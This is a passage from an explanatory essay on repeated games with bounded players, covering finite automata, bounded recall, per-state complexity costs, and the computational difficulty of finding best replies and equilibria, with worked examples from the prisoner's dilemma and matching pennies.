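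Suppose the game goes on forever, Row's machine has k states, and Column's has m, where m is much larger than k. A large enough opponent can eventually predict any fixed machine of Row's. But Ben-Porath proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) that the value still converges to 0 as both machines grow, even if m is a polynomial in k, such as k<sup>10</sup>. Neyman's survey gives the result for any m subexponential in k.

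In the proof, Row tosses a coin k times before the game and builds a machine that repeats the resulting sequence, whatever Column does. In the first pass through the sequence, every toss is new to Column, so he matches about half of them. By the later passes he has seen the whole sequence, and the hard part of the proof is showing that he can't use what he has seen.

Column's machine carries nothing from one pass to the next except its current state. Each of its m states fixes a rule for guessing the next k tosses. Since Row made the tosses at random, the chance that a given rule guesses much more than half of them correctly falls exponentially with k. The chance that at least one of the m rules does so is at most m times as large. If m is subexponential in k, this product still goes to zero as k grows, so very likely none of Column's states does well over a whole pass.

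With 1,000 tosses, for example, the chance that a given rule matches at least 60% of them is less than one in 480 million. If Column has a million states, the chance that any of them does this is less than one in 480. So with a thousand times as many states as Row, he can expect to win at most about 0.2 points per round, which is a generous upper limit.

Column gains a real advantage once m is exponential in k. Neyman's survey proves that Column can win almost every round if m is larger than about 2<sup>k</sup>. The proof describes a machine for Column that contains a long list of random guesses about Row's next k moves and plays the best reply to the first guess. If Row makes a move that doesn't fit, the machine goes on to the next guess. If all k moves fit, Row's machine must have returned to an earlier state, because it has only k states. Column's machine also contains a guess about which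 state this was. If that is right too, both machines enter a loop in which Column wins every round. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/(k × 2<sup>k</sup>), so a list several times longer than k × 2<sup>k</sup> almost certainly contains a success. If Row's machine has 1,000 states, however, the number of states Column needs has more than 300 digits.

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) showed that 2<sup>k</sup> is the exact threshold for near-perfect prediction in matching pennies, but that Column's advantage does not jump there. With about 1.999<sup>k</sup> states, Column already wins nearly every round. How the advantage grows below the threshold remained an open problem in general. Neyman conjectured that it grows continuously except for at most one jump.

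There is a complete answer when Row's machine ignores Column's moves, as the coin-tossing machine does. Neyman, in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, gives a formula that treats (log m)/k as the amount of information that Column can have about Row's move in each round. For matching pennies it gives these shares of rounds won, in the limit as k grows:

| Column's number of states | Rounds that Column wins |
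|---|---|
| subexponential in k | 50% |
| 2<sup>k/100</sup> | 56% |
| 2<sup>k/10</sup> | 68% |
| 2<sup>k/2</sup> | 89% |
| 2<sup>k</sup> | 100% |

Even a player with unlimited memory has to observe a machine with k states before he can predict and exploit it, and a game with a known end may not give him enough time. Neyman and Spencer report that he can exploit the machine if the number of rounds is much larger than k log k. Neyman conjectured that he gains nothing if the game is much shorter than that. If this is right, a machine with about as many states as the game has rounds can punish an unlimited opponent at random, and he won't learn to predict it before the game ends.

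With three players, extra memory can also let two players coordinate secretly against the third. In an example from Neyman's survey, two players can hold a third to a payoff of 5 if they randomise independently, and to 4 if they coordinate their random moves without his knowledge. They have no private channel, and he sees every move. But if one of the two has a much larger machine than he does, she can memorise a long random sequence that her partner plays and coordinate with it when her partner repeats it, while his machine is too small to learn it. This harsher punishment supports an equilibrium in which each player gets close to 4, which would be impossible if the third player could always get 5.

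### Can more memory be a disadvantage?

In zero-sum games, more memory never hurts, although it may be of little use, but it can hurt in games where players gain from cooperation. Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), studied an endless game between a player without limits and one who must choose a finite machine. They considered only connected machines, which can get from any state to any other. Grim is not connected, because it never leaves its punishment state. Against a connected machine no mistake has permanent consequences, so the unlimited player can find a best reply by trial and error, and the rounds this takes don't affect his long-run average.

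Gilboa and Samet proved that the player with more memory has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every machine the opponent could choose. This can work against him because it makes him predictable. The weaker player knows that he will find the best reply to whatever machine she chooses, so she can choose one whose best reply suits her. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail" and subtitled their paper *The Tyranny of the Weak*.

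A three-state machine is enough to do this in the prisoner's dilemma. Row alternates between cooperating and defecting as long as Column cooperates. If Column defects when Row cooperates, she defects until he has cooperated twice. If he defects when she defects, she keeps defecting until he cooperates. Column has three main options. If he always cooperates, he gets 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5. If he defects whenever she cooperates, he gets 4, 0 and 0 in turn, an average of 1⅓. If he always defects, his average is 1. He therefore cooperates in every round, and Row averages 3.5 points to his 1.5.

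Row's certainty that Column will always find the best reply hurts him. He would be better off if she believed that he was too stubborn or too simple to adapt. In a zero-sum game this certainty doesn't help her, because anything she gains is his loss. Gilboa and Samet found that in such games Column, the unlimited player, can drive her average payoff down to what she would get if he knew her moves, even if she may choose a finite machine of any size.

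A third party may also profit from a difference in memory. Rubinstein describes a model that he and Michele Piccione published in 2003, in which a seller offers a service every day to two buyers. The service is worth 6 to the first buyer and 4 to the second. Going to the seller costs each buyer 3, and they learn the day's price only on arrival. Each buyer goes if the service is worth at least 3 more to him than the price he expects. He predicts the price from patterns in past prices, but the first buyer can use only the last three prices and the second can use the last four.

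With a constant price, the seller can earn at most 3 a day. He charges 3 and serves the first buyer alone, since a price low enough to attract both would bring in at most 2. But he can earn more by repeating a cycle of 16 prices, each either high (H, a price of 5) or low (L, a price of 1):

HHHHLHHLLHLHLLLL.

Every possible run of four prices occurs exactly once in each cycle, so the last four prices determine the next one. For example, four high prices are always followed by a low one. The last three prices don't help predict the next one, because each run of three is followed once by a 5 and once by a 1.

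The first buyer therefore expects an average price of 3 every day. He always goes, and pays 5 on half the days and 1 on the others. The second buyer knows tomorrow's price and goes only when it is 1. The seller earns an average of 3 a day from the first buyer and 0.5 from the second, or 3.5 in all. The second buyer pays much less, but his better memory doesn't make him better off. The service is worth 4 to him, and he spends 3 on the trip and 1 on the price, so he breaks even. The first buyer also breaks even on average, so the seller gets the whole benefit of the difference in memory by using it to tell the two buyers apart.

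### Other ways to measure complexity

The buyers in this model have bounded recall, meaning they see only the recent past. *Limits of correlation* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) describes bounded recall and finite automata as the two most common ways to limit complexity in repeated games. A strategy based on both players' moves in the last r rounds of a prisoner's dilemma needs a machine with at most 4<sup>r</sup> states, which is about a million for a recall of ten rounds.

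A player with long recall may be worse at counting than a small machine. Once both players have cooperated for r rounds, a player who recalls only the last r rounds sees the same history each round and has to keep making the same move. In a game of 100 rounds, a player who recalls 98 rounds therefore can't wait until the last round to defect. Grim is then an equilibrium for two such players if they can see their own past moves as well as each other's. No strategy with a recall of 98 rounds can count to the end of the game, as a 100-state machine can, even though some of these strategies would take an astronomical number of states to write as machines. Unraveling depends on whether players can still count under the limit, and the total amount of memory is a poor guide to that.

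Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that bounded recall resembles finite automata in zero-sum games. If one player recalls r rounds and the other's recall is subexponential in r, the second player has almost no advantage in a long game. The first player can again repeat a random sequence, and as with the seller's prices, the sequence can be much longer than her recall. She only needs to ensure that no run of r moves occurs twice, so that the last r moves always determine the next one. Neyman adds that in a finite game even an opponent with perfect memory gains almost nothing, unless the number of rounds is exponential in r.

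Cooperation is also possible with perceptrons, which add weighted inputs and choose a move according to whether the sum exceeds a threshold. When one player uses a finite automaton and the other a perceptron, there is an equilibrium with cooperation in almost all rounds if both machines are simple enough and the game is long enough. This remains true when the automaton may have more than T states. Neither type of machine can carry out all the other's strategies, so it makes no sense to rank them by size alone.

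Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer, have unlimited working memory, so a limit has to apply to the length of their program instead. Chen, Tang and Wang, in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, credit Megiddo and Wigderson with showing in 1986 that such a limit can approximately sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though only under an additional hypothesis. They also cite Lacôte's 2005 result that cooperation is possible in finitely repeated games if and only if the Kolmogorov complexity of one player's strategy (the length of the shortest program that produces it) is substantially smaller than the number of rounds. As with automata, limiting one of the two players is enough.

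A last approach limits how unpredictable a player can be. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss. Neyman and Okada introduced strategic entropy in *Strategic Entropy and Complexity in Repeated Games* and used it to study both automata and bounded recall. If a player's entropy per round is limited and her opponent is unrestricted, the best she can do in a long game follows from a formula in Neyman and Okada (2000).

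In matching pennies, suppose Row has half a bit of randomness per round. She can toss a fair coin in half of the rounds and play predictably in the rest. Column then wins every predictable round and breaks even on average in the others, so Row loses an average of 0.5 points per round. She would do worse if she used a coin in every round that shows one side 89% of the time, because Column would always bet on that side and win an average of 0.78 points per round.

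## What changes when complexity has a cost instead of a cap?

A cap on states rules out large machines but gives players no reason to prefer a smaller one among those allowed. Ariel Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), the founding paper of another line of work, lets players use a machine of any size but assumes they prefer a smaller one when it earns as much. Rubinstein's game never ends, so cooperation is already an equilibrium without limits on the players, and a tiny cost for each state can remove it. This is close to the opposite of Neyman's theorem, in which a cap on states makes cooperation possible in a game with a known last round. The two results are often cited together as if both showed that limited players cooperate.

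### Threats that nobody carries out

In Rubinstein's model, each player chooses a finite machine and cares first about her long-run average payoff. If two machines earn the same average, she prefers the one with fewer states. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Rubinstein interprets them as a tiny fee that the player pays in every round for every state she keeps, whether or not her machine visits it. She would still add a million states to raise her average by a thousandth of a point, so the fee only makes her drop states that don't raise her average.

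Even a small cost per state means that two grim machines are no longer in equilibrium. When they play each other, they cooperate in every round and never enter their punishment states. Row can therefore delete hers, leaving a one-state machine that always cooperates, and still average 3. Nothing then deters Column from switching to constant defection and averaging 4. Row's best reply is to defect as well, and both end up with 1. Tit-for-tat fails against itself for the same reason, since neither machine ever uses its defecting state.

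Rubinstein compares this to social institutions and human abilities that decay when unused. A threat that works perfectly is never carried out, so a player who considers only her own costs sees no reason to maintain it.

### Cycles that survive the cost

A threat can survive if it consists of states that the player needs anyway. Rubinstein's solution, semi-perfect equilibrium, requires that neither player wants to change machines at the start or in any later round of play. If a machine uses a state only in the first few rounds, its owner will want to drop that state afterwards. Two fixed machines eventually repeat a cycle, so in a semi-perfect equilibrium every state must belong to the cycle.

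When extra states are costly, no machine in equilibrium visits the same state twice within a cycle. Suppose that Row's machine is in the same state in rounds 11 and 14. Column could then repeat his moves from rounds 11 to 13 for ever, and Row's machine would repeat its moves too. If those three rounds paid Column more than the cycle's average, he would gain by repeating them. If they paid less, he would gain by skipping them. They must therefore pay exactly the average, so he could earn the same with a machine of only three states. His present machine has at least four, provided that no state of either machine recurs earlier or after a shorter gap. He would switch to the smaller machine because it earns the same with fewer states, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

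The other result is that both players change their moves at the same time. In an earlier example, the players alternated between mutual cooperation and rounds where only Row defects, for averages of 3.5 and 1.5. Column cooperates in every round, and he needs two cooperating states only to check that Row defects no more often than agreed. If he merges them into one state that always cooperates, his average stays at 1.5 if Row keeps to the pattern, but he can no longer check, so Row will defect every time. More generally, if Column repeats a move while Row changes hers, his extra state only counts rounds. He can do without it by staying in the earlier state until he sees her change.

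After a round of mutual cooperation, the next round must therefore be mutual cooperation or mutual defection. After a round in which only one player defects, exactly one player must defect in the next round too, so a cycle can't mix the two patterns.

This leaves cycles that contain mutual cooperation and perhaps mutual defection. Take one with ten rounds of cooperation followed by five of defection, and suppose that Row defects in the tenth round. Column's machine can respond only by moving to one of its fifteen states. The harshest response is to start the five rounds of defection, but these were about to start anyway, so Row gets 4 instead of 3 without being punished. If the cycle contained no defection, Column's machine could not punish her at all.

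A cycle with several blocks of defection is harder to rule out, because a deviation just before a short block could send Column's machine to a long one. Rubinstein's proof covers this case too. If Row defects in a round where both should cooperate, Column's machine moves to some point in the cycle, and Row can carry on from there. This deters her only if the rounds she skips have a higher average payoff than the whole cycle. The skipped stretch must then include mutual cooperation. We can end it at its last cooperative round, which can only raise its average, because the rounds removed give her 1 each. The same argument applies to a defection in that last cooperative round, which would also have to make her skip an above-average stretch, starting with the next round. Repeating this gives a chain of stretches, and because the cycle is finite, one of them must eventually begin where an earlier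 one began. Between those two points, the stretches cover the cycle a whole number of times, so their average payoff must equal the cycle's. But each stretch is above average, which is a contradiction. Row must therefore be able to gain by defecting somewhere in the cycle.

Apart from constant defection, the only solutions left are those in which the players take turns at defecting alone. Rubinstein describes the simplest one in his 2021 essay under the name "give and take". Each machine has two states:

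- In Take, it defects. It moves to Give if the opponent cooperates, and otherwise stays in Take.
- In Give, it cooperates and then moves to Take, whatever the opponent does.

One player starts in Take and the other in Give. Each alternates between earning 4 and 0, an average of 2. If Column refuses to give, Row's machine stays in Take and he gets 1 per round until he gives. If he gives when he could take, he gets 3 instead of 4. A one-state machine would earn him at most 1.5 on average. Row can keep the threat of punishment because it only requires staying in Take, which she uses every other round anyway.

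The turns needn't be equal. If Row defects alone in two rounds out of three and Column in the third, Row averages 2⅔ and Column 1⅓. Rubinstein showed that any such division with whole numbers of turns is a solution, provided both players average more than 1. Since a lone defection brings the two players 4 points in total, an equal division gives them an average of 2 each, compared with 3 each from mutual cooperation.

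### Defecting first to keep the threat

Mutual cooperation returns if the players choose their machines once and can't remove states from them later. The solution is then an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which a state is worth keeping if the machine uses it at least once. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) analysed this version.

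Players can keep threats in their strategies by carrying them out at the start. Rubinstein's essay describes a machine with two states, Showoff and Cooperative. It starts in Showoff, where it defects and moves to Cooperative only if the opponent defects too. In Cooperative it cooperates, and it returns to Showoff only if the opponent defects. When two of these machines meet, both defect in the first round and cooperate in every later round.

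| Row's machine against Column's Showoff machine | Row's payoffs | Average | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same machine | 1, 3, 3, 3, … | 3 | 2 |
| always defect | 1, 4, 1, 4, … | 5/2 | 1 |
| always cooperate | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 1 |

Constant defection earns Row 4 whenever Column's machine is in Cooperative, but each such defection sends the machine back to Showoff, where Row gets 1. If Row always cooperates, Column's machine never leaves Showoff. A larger machine can't average more than 3 either, because every defection against a cooperating opponent gains one point and then loses at least two. Row therefore needs both states, and the pair of machines is an equilibrium.

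Rubinstein already used an example of this kind in the 1986 paper to show how his solution differs from a Nash equilibrium. From the second round on, the Showoff state is as idle as grim's punishment state, and a player who could revise her machine would delete it. Rubinstein and Abreu's result therefore qualifies the earlier one without refuting it. If a state's complexity counts only once, when the player chooses her machine, she can't save anything by removing the state later, and cooperation survives. If it counts in every round, she will be tempted to remove the state once she has used it.

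Even in the more lenient version, the cost rules out most of the equilibrium payoffs that the folk theorem allows. Those payoffs fill a four-sided area with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1). The cost leaves only payoffs on two lines that cross at (2, 2). The line from (1, 1) to (3, 3) comes from mixing mutual defection with mutual cooperation, and the line from (1, 3) to (3, 1) comes from taking turns. The averages of 3.5 and 1.5 are on neither line. Rubinstein and Abreu call this a "striking discontinuity", because the area shrinks to two lines as soon as complexity has any cost, even one too small to affect a choice between different payoffs.

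The two machines must also be the same size, as Hernández and Solan (2014) explain in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*. If Row's machine has m states, Column can find a best reply by choosing one move for each state, and a machine with m states can carry out that plan. The same holds with the roles reversed, so neither player ever needs a larger machine than the other's.

### Paying for attention as well

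Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, measured a machine's complexity by both its states and the transitions between them, and cooperation disappeared again.

The Showoff machine illustrates the problem. Each state needs two arrows, one for each move the opponent might make. But when two of these machines play each other, Column always defects when Row is in the Showoff state and always cooperates when Row is in the Cooperative state. Row can therefore replace each pair of arrows with a single arrow that ignores Column's move. Her new machine defects once, then cooperates forever, and earns the same average of 3 with half the arrows. Column can now defect forever without being punished.

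Give and take fails in the same way. A player in Take checks whether her opponent gives, which he always does in equilibrium. She can save an arrow by moving to Give whatever he does, but he will then stop giving. In every equilibrium that Rubinstein and Abreu found, each state of one machine always meets the same state of the other, so a player learns nothing from her opponent's moves. If monitoring is penalized at all, both players stop monitoring, and the best reply to an opponent who isn't monitoring is to defect. Counting states penalizes a player for being able to punish, but not for monitoring whether she has a reason to.

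### Random machines bring the folk theorem back

These results assume that each player picks a single machine. Hernández and Solan let the players randomise among machines, and they subtract a small amount c per state from the average payoff. As c falls to zero, the equilibria cover every feasible outcome that gives both players more than 1. If each player must instead pick a single machine, the outcomes stay on the same two lines when c is positive but small.

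In the main example, Row averages 7/6 and Column 19/6, from a six-round cycle with one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation and three in which only Column defects. In the last part of this cycle, Row keeps cooperating while Column changes his move, a pattern that single machines can't sustain. The players start with k<sup>3</sup> rounds of mutual defection, where k is a large number, so that the punishment is part of normal play. They then play a long fixed pattern of cooperation and defection before repeating the six-round cycle forever. To save states, each machine reuses states from the fixed pattern for part of the cycle. A few of these shared states must accept either move from the opponent, and an opponent who knew which ones could cheat there without being punished. Each player therefore draws one of k/4 versions of the machine, each with the shared states in different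 places.

With k = 400, each machine has about 64 million states and comes in 100 versions. The paper's conditions then allow a price of 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> points per state, so the whole machine costs about 0.03 points a round. To test a guess about the shared states, a cheat needs roughly another 64 million states, because a wrong guess sets off the long punishment and the machine has to get through it before it can try again. Each guess therefore costs about 0.03 points a round and has a 1% chance of finding a gain of less than 3 points. If states cost nothing, the search would be worthwhile and this equilibrium would fail. The price on states protects the agreement here, much as the cap on states protected the business cards. In both cases, cheating takes many extra states because the opponent chooses at random.

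### A charge for counting rounds

A cost can also help cooperation in a game with a known end, because counting the rounds takes memory. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) presents a general model in which players choose programs and incur charges for the computation they use, which may be running time, memory or program length. In its version of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program that uses memory incurs a charge of at least α, and a program without memory incurs none. Each program receives the opponent's last move as input, so tit-for-tat, which only copies that move, needs no memory.

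Halpern and Pass also assume discounting, so that a point in round m is worth δ<sup>m</sup>, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. With the payoffs used here, a defection against tit-for-tat in round m gains Row one point at once and loses her three in the next round. It changes her total by δ<sup>m</sup>(1 − 3δ), which is negative. Only a defection in the last round pays. It gains δ<sup>T</sup>, but Row needs memory to time it. If α is at least δ<sup>T</sup>, the gain doesn't cover the charge. (Halpern and Pass use payoffs with a gain of two points, so their condition is α ≥ 2δ<sup>T</sup>.)

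| Rounds (T) | Charge that is enough if δ = 0.9 | Charge that is enough if δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | less than 10<sup>−45</sup> | 0.00004 |

With discounting, any positive charge for memory is enough to prevent the last defection if the game is long enough, because the player counts the charge in full but discounts a gain that lies far in the future. Without discounting, the last defection is worth a full point however long the game is, so a charge of a hundredth of a point won't prevent it. Halpern and Pass note that their argument still works in that case if the charge for memory grows without limit as the game gets longer.

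A player whose program has no memory might randomize, hoping to defect in the last round. In a game of three rounds, suppose that Row cooperates first and then defects with probability p whenever she sees that Column has just cooperated. If Column plays tit-for-tat, Column cooperates in rounds 1 and 2, so Row is equally likely to defect in round 2 and in round 3. On average this changes her total by pδ<sup>2</sup>(1 − 2δ), which is a loss whenever δ is above one half. The game must have more than two rounds, because in a two-round game Row receives an input only in the last round and could defect whenever she receives one.

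Always-cooperate seems simpler than tit-for-tat, and in Rubinstein's model it displaces tit-for-tat because it has one state instead of two. Halpern and Pass avoid this by charging for memory, which neither program uses. Both programs are therefore free, and both earn 3 in every round against tit-for-tat. Row gains nothing by switching to always-cooperate, but she loses nothing either, so the equilibrium depends on a tie. Halpern and Pass say that they could also charge for computation or randomness, as long as programs as simple as tit-for-tat remain free. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), an earlier statement of the result, describes tit-for-tat as needing "very little memory". The difference between very little and none is crucial, because if copying the opponent's move cost even slightly more than ignoring it, Row would switch to always-cooperate and Column would defect.

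If only Row loses payoff for using memory, she still plays tit-for-tat, while Column cooperates until the last round and then defects. The same happens when only one machine has a limited number of states.

Halpern and Pass present their result as an explanation of why people cooperate, and they find Neyman's equilibria too complicated to explain this. But they acknowledge that a suitable choice of costs can turn any strategies that a computer could carry out into an equilibrium, so a cost explains behaviour only if there is separate evidence for it. They propose an experiment in which the players can see a counter of the remaining rounds. If people then behave differently, remembering the round number was probably costly for them. They note that competitive swimmers use counters that show how many laps remain.

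Costs can also eliminate equilibria. If randomising has an extra cost in rock-paper-scissors, no equilibrium exists, because each player would rather avoid the cost and play the best fixed reply, and no pair of fixed choices is stable. The same cost would also make the business cards fail, because each player would pick a fixed card to avoid the cost of drawing one at random, and the other could then count the rounds.

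### Losing the counter or losing the threat

Suppose that each state costs 0.02 points for the whole of a 100-round game without discounting. To defect against grim in the last round, a player needs 98 more states than grim has, so that she can count the rounds. These states cost 1.96 points and gain her only one, so she does better without them. The cost also removes grim's threat to punish defection, because the punishment state costs 0.02 points and gains nothing while it stays unused. A low enough cost per state would make counting worthwhile, but any cost at all is a reason to drop an unused punishment state.

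If both players use the Showoff machine, each loses two points in the first round but keeps the threat to punish defection. They then cooperate for 99 rounds and earn 298 points each, less 0.04 for their two states. A player who wants to gain one point by defecting in round 100 needs 97 extra states, which cost 1.94 points. A player who always defects saves one state but earns only 250 points. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it remains one at any price between about 0.0103 and 48 points per state. At lower prices, the extra point from defecting in round 100 exceeds the cost of the states needed to count the rounds.

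The equilibrium depends on the players being unable to drop the Showoff state after round 1 and able to watch each other for free. If they also receive the opponent's last move as an input and can copy it without an extra state, tit-for-tat is no more complex than always-cooperate. The players then don't need to defect first, and both can cooperate in all 100 rounds.

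## Can limited players find these equilibria, and do they last?

The theorems so far limit the machine that plays the game but not the player who chooses it. In the example with 1,000 rounds and 4,000 states, Row's machine has too few free states to count the rounds, yet Row is supposed to know that no other machine of that size would do better. There are about 10<sup>30,020</sup> ways to fill in the actions and transitions of such a machine. Rubinstein acknowledges the same gap in his model, where players don't want even one idle state but find the best machine without effort. Neyman measures a strategy by the size of the smallest machine that can carry it out, which doesn't reflect how hard the strategy was to find.

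Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best reply that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find that reply. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, describe this as a decision problem that isn't "closed". *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Christos Papadimitriou called the difficulty of choosing a strategy design complexity and the difficulty of playing it decision complexity. A bound on an automaton's states limits only decision complexity.

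### Finding a best reply

If Row knows Column's machine and has no limit on her own, she can easily find her best reply. She starts from the last round and works backwards, noting for each of his states which of her two moves is better. With 4,000 states and 1,000 rounds she has to evaluate 8 million moves, which a computer does almost at once. In an endless game she looks for the cycle of his states that gives her the highest average. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) showed that the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. If the number of players can grow, the problem becomes difficult, because Row has to track the combination of all her opponents' states, and ten opponents with ten states each have 10 billion combinations.

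Uncertainty about a single opponent has a similar effect. In *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, Ben-Porath (1990) studied a player who knows only the probabilities with which her opponent picks each machine. He found that she can't compute a best reply in polynomial time, or even check whether a given machine is one.

The difficulty comes from a link to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether one choice of truth values can meet every condition in a list, where a condition might be "x is true or y is false". The problem is NP-complete: a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Suppose Column draws one of several machines, one for each condition. Every machine defects at first, while Row sets the truth values by cooperating for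 true and defecting for false. The machine then cooperates for ever if her values meet its condition and defects for ever otherwise. Row can average 4 against every machine only if her opening moves meet all the conditions, so finding her best reply would solve the satisfiability problem.

Ben-Porath also found that the problem can again be solved in polynomial time if Row knows in advance how many machines Column may be choosing from, for example because she knows a limit on their size. This matters for Neyman's theorem, in which the players draw their machines at random.

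A limit on Row's own machine makes her choice hard even when she knows which machine Column will use. Papadimitriou studied such players in *On players with a bounded number of states* (1992). The satisfiability problem again shows why the limit matters. Suppose Column's machine tests Row once for each condition and defects during the tests. In each test she must play a fixed opening signal and then spell out truth values that meet that condition, with fixed moves in between so that the signal can't occur anywhere else. If she passes every test, he cooperates forever, and if she fails one, he defects forever.

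Without a limit on her machine's states, Row can use different truth values in each test, and finding moves that pass is easy. But if her machine has only as many states as one test has rounds, it must repeat the same moves in every test, so one set of truth values has to satisfy every condition. Finding a machine that passes is then NP-complete. So the limit that keeps a player from counting the rounds can also make it much harder for her to choose well.

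A player facing an opponent with bounded recall may be able to compute the best reply but lack the memory to play it. *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) studies strategies that look only at the last k rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma of T rounds, its method finds the best reply in a number of steps proportional to at most T × 2<sup>2k+1</sup>, which is 800 for one round of recall and a game of 100 rounds. But the paper also proves that a strategy with one round of recall can have a best reply that no fixed amount of recall is enough to play. For example, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to defect only in the last round, which a player with short recall can't time in a long game.

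All these methods start from a description of the opponent. A player who has to learn that description by playing may run out of rounds, as Fortnow and Whang show in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. Their example is a machine that defects until Row happens to play a secret sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as she defects. If the machine has n states, the sequence can have n − 1 moves. However Row searches, she will leave at least one sequence of that length unplayed in the first 2<sup>n−1</sup> rounds. She can therefore play a whole game of 1,000 rounds against an 11-state machine without finding its sequence.

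### Opponents that no program can answer

Nachbar and Zame point out that a Turing machine can always find the best reply to an automaton. But if Column may use a Turing machine too, this is no longer always possible. Vicki Knoblauch proved in 1994 that in the endless prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a program can play have a best reply that no program can play. Fortnow and Whang found such a strategy that runs in polynomial time. Every program that plays against it falls short of the best possible average by at least one point per round, even if mistakes in an initial learning period don't count.

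For example, suppose all computer programs are numbered, and Column plays grim except in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. He treats Row's move in round 2<sup>n</sup> as a guess about what program n does when given its own number as input. Defecting is right if the program stops and prints 0, cooperating is right if it stops and prints anything else, and either move is right if it never stops. Column doesn't know the answers, but he runs the programs a little further after each round. If he finds that a guess was wrong, he defects from then on.

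A player with a complete list of right answers would average 3, since the guessing rounds become too rare to affect the average, but no program can produce that list. Suppose a program plays for Row. Somebody could write a second program that takes a number n and works out what Row's program would do in round 2<sup>n</sup> if Column were still cooperating. It prints 0 if Row's program would cooperate and 1 if it would defect. The second program has a number too, and Row's guess about it is always wrong. Column eventually finds out, and her average falls to at most 1.

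Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, identified all the two-player games in which this can happen. They are the games in which a player can earn more than the minimum the other can hold her to. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row can earn 3 or 4, but Column can hold her to 1. Matching pennies doesn't qualify, because Row can win a point by guessing whichever side Column shows, so he can't punish her for an earlier wrong answer. Fortnow and Whang proved that in matching pennies a single program is a best reply to every strategy that runs in polynomial time. The power to punish, which cooperation depends on, therefore also makes it impossible to compute a best reply to some opponents.

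Limiting the Turing machines that players can use narrows the range of possible opponents, but finding a best reply can still be hard. Chen, Tang and Wang restricted running time and storage space and found that the best reply to a strategy with limited running time can be much harder to compute than the strategy itself.

These results rule out a program that replies well to every opponent. An equilibrium requires less, since each player needs a best reply only to the strategy the other uses. If that strategy is grim, and neither player can count to the end of the game, the best reply is easy to find. The results are more of a problem for players who have no shared expectation and must work out which strategy their opponent is using.

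### Equilibria in larger groups

Two players can quickly find an equilibrium of an endless game. Each works out how to keep the other's payoff low and threatens to do so. Michael Littman and Peter Stone turned this idea into a polynomial-time algorithm in 2005. With three or more players, the search can be much harder, according to *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007).

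One obstacle is that two players may be unable to work out how to punish a third. In an example from the paper, players 1 and 2 each name a point in a network of n points and give it one of three colours. Player 3 picks one of these two players and guesses which point that player named. He wins if he guesses correctly, if the two gave the same point different colours, or if they gave linked points the same colour. If the whole network can be coloured so that linked points always differ, players 1 and 2 can follow such a colouring and hold him to an average of 1/n. Otherwise, he can get at least 1/n + 1/(3n<sup>2</sup>). Anyone who could compute the harshest punishment could therefore tell whether the network has such a colouring, which is an NP-complete problem.

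Borgs and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium is in general no easier when the players avoid computing the harshest punishment. They take any one-shot game for two players and add a third, the "kibitzer", who picks one of the two and suggests a different move. That player pays him whatever the suggested move would have gained, or receives from him whatever it would have lost. Each of the three can guarantee an average of 0, and their payoffs always add up to 0, so in equilibrium nobody averages more. The kibitzer therefore never has a profitable suggestion, so the other two must be playing an equilibrium of the original game in every round, and repetition hasn't made it any easier to find one.

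Finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method for finding it. Borgs and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of an endless game with three players is also PPAD-complete, even if the players accept a small error and every payoff is −1, 0 or 1.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept Borgs and colleagues' proof but dispute the conclusion. They argue that finding equilibria efficiently matters mainly when players have limited computing power, yet Borgs and colleagues allow a player who deviates to use unlimited computing power. Borgs and colleagues also assume that players can't remember private information from earlier rounds. Halpern and colleagues limit everyone to polynomial time, including a player who deviates, and let players remember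 private information. If secure public-key encryption exists, a polynomial-time algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium.

In their equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of moves until somebody deviates. Each of the others then creates a pair of keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private one that decrypts it. They announce the public keys through their moves, by treating some moves as 0 and others as 1. One of them chooses a random number, encrypts it and sends it to the other punishers, again through moves. They feed this number into a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the number, and use the output to coordinate their punishment. The deviator sees every move but can't decrypt the message, so he can't predict what they will do.

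The network example shows why a shared secret helps. If players 1 and 2 can secretly agree on a random point in each round, they both name that point and colour it red. They never contradict each other, and player 3 guesses correctly with probability 1/n. Players 1 and 2 no longer need to know whether the network has a proper colouring. In general, players can quickly compute the harshest coordinated punishment by linear programming, and encryption lets them carry it out in front of the player they are punishing.

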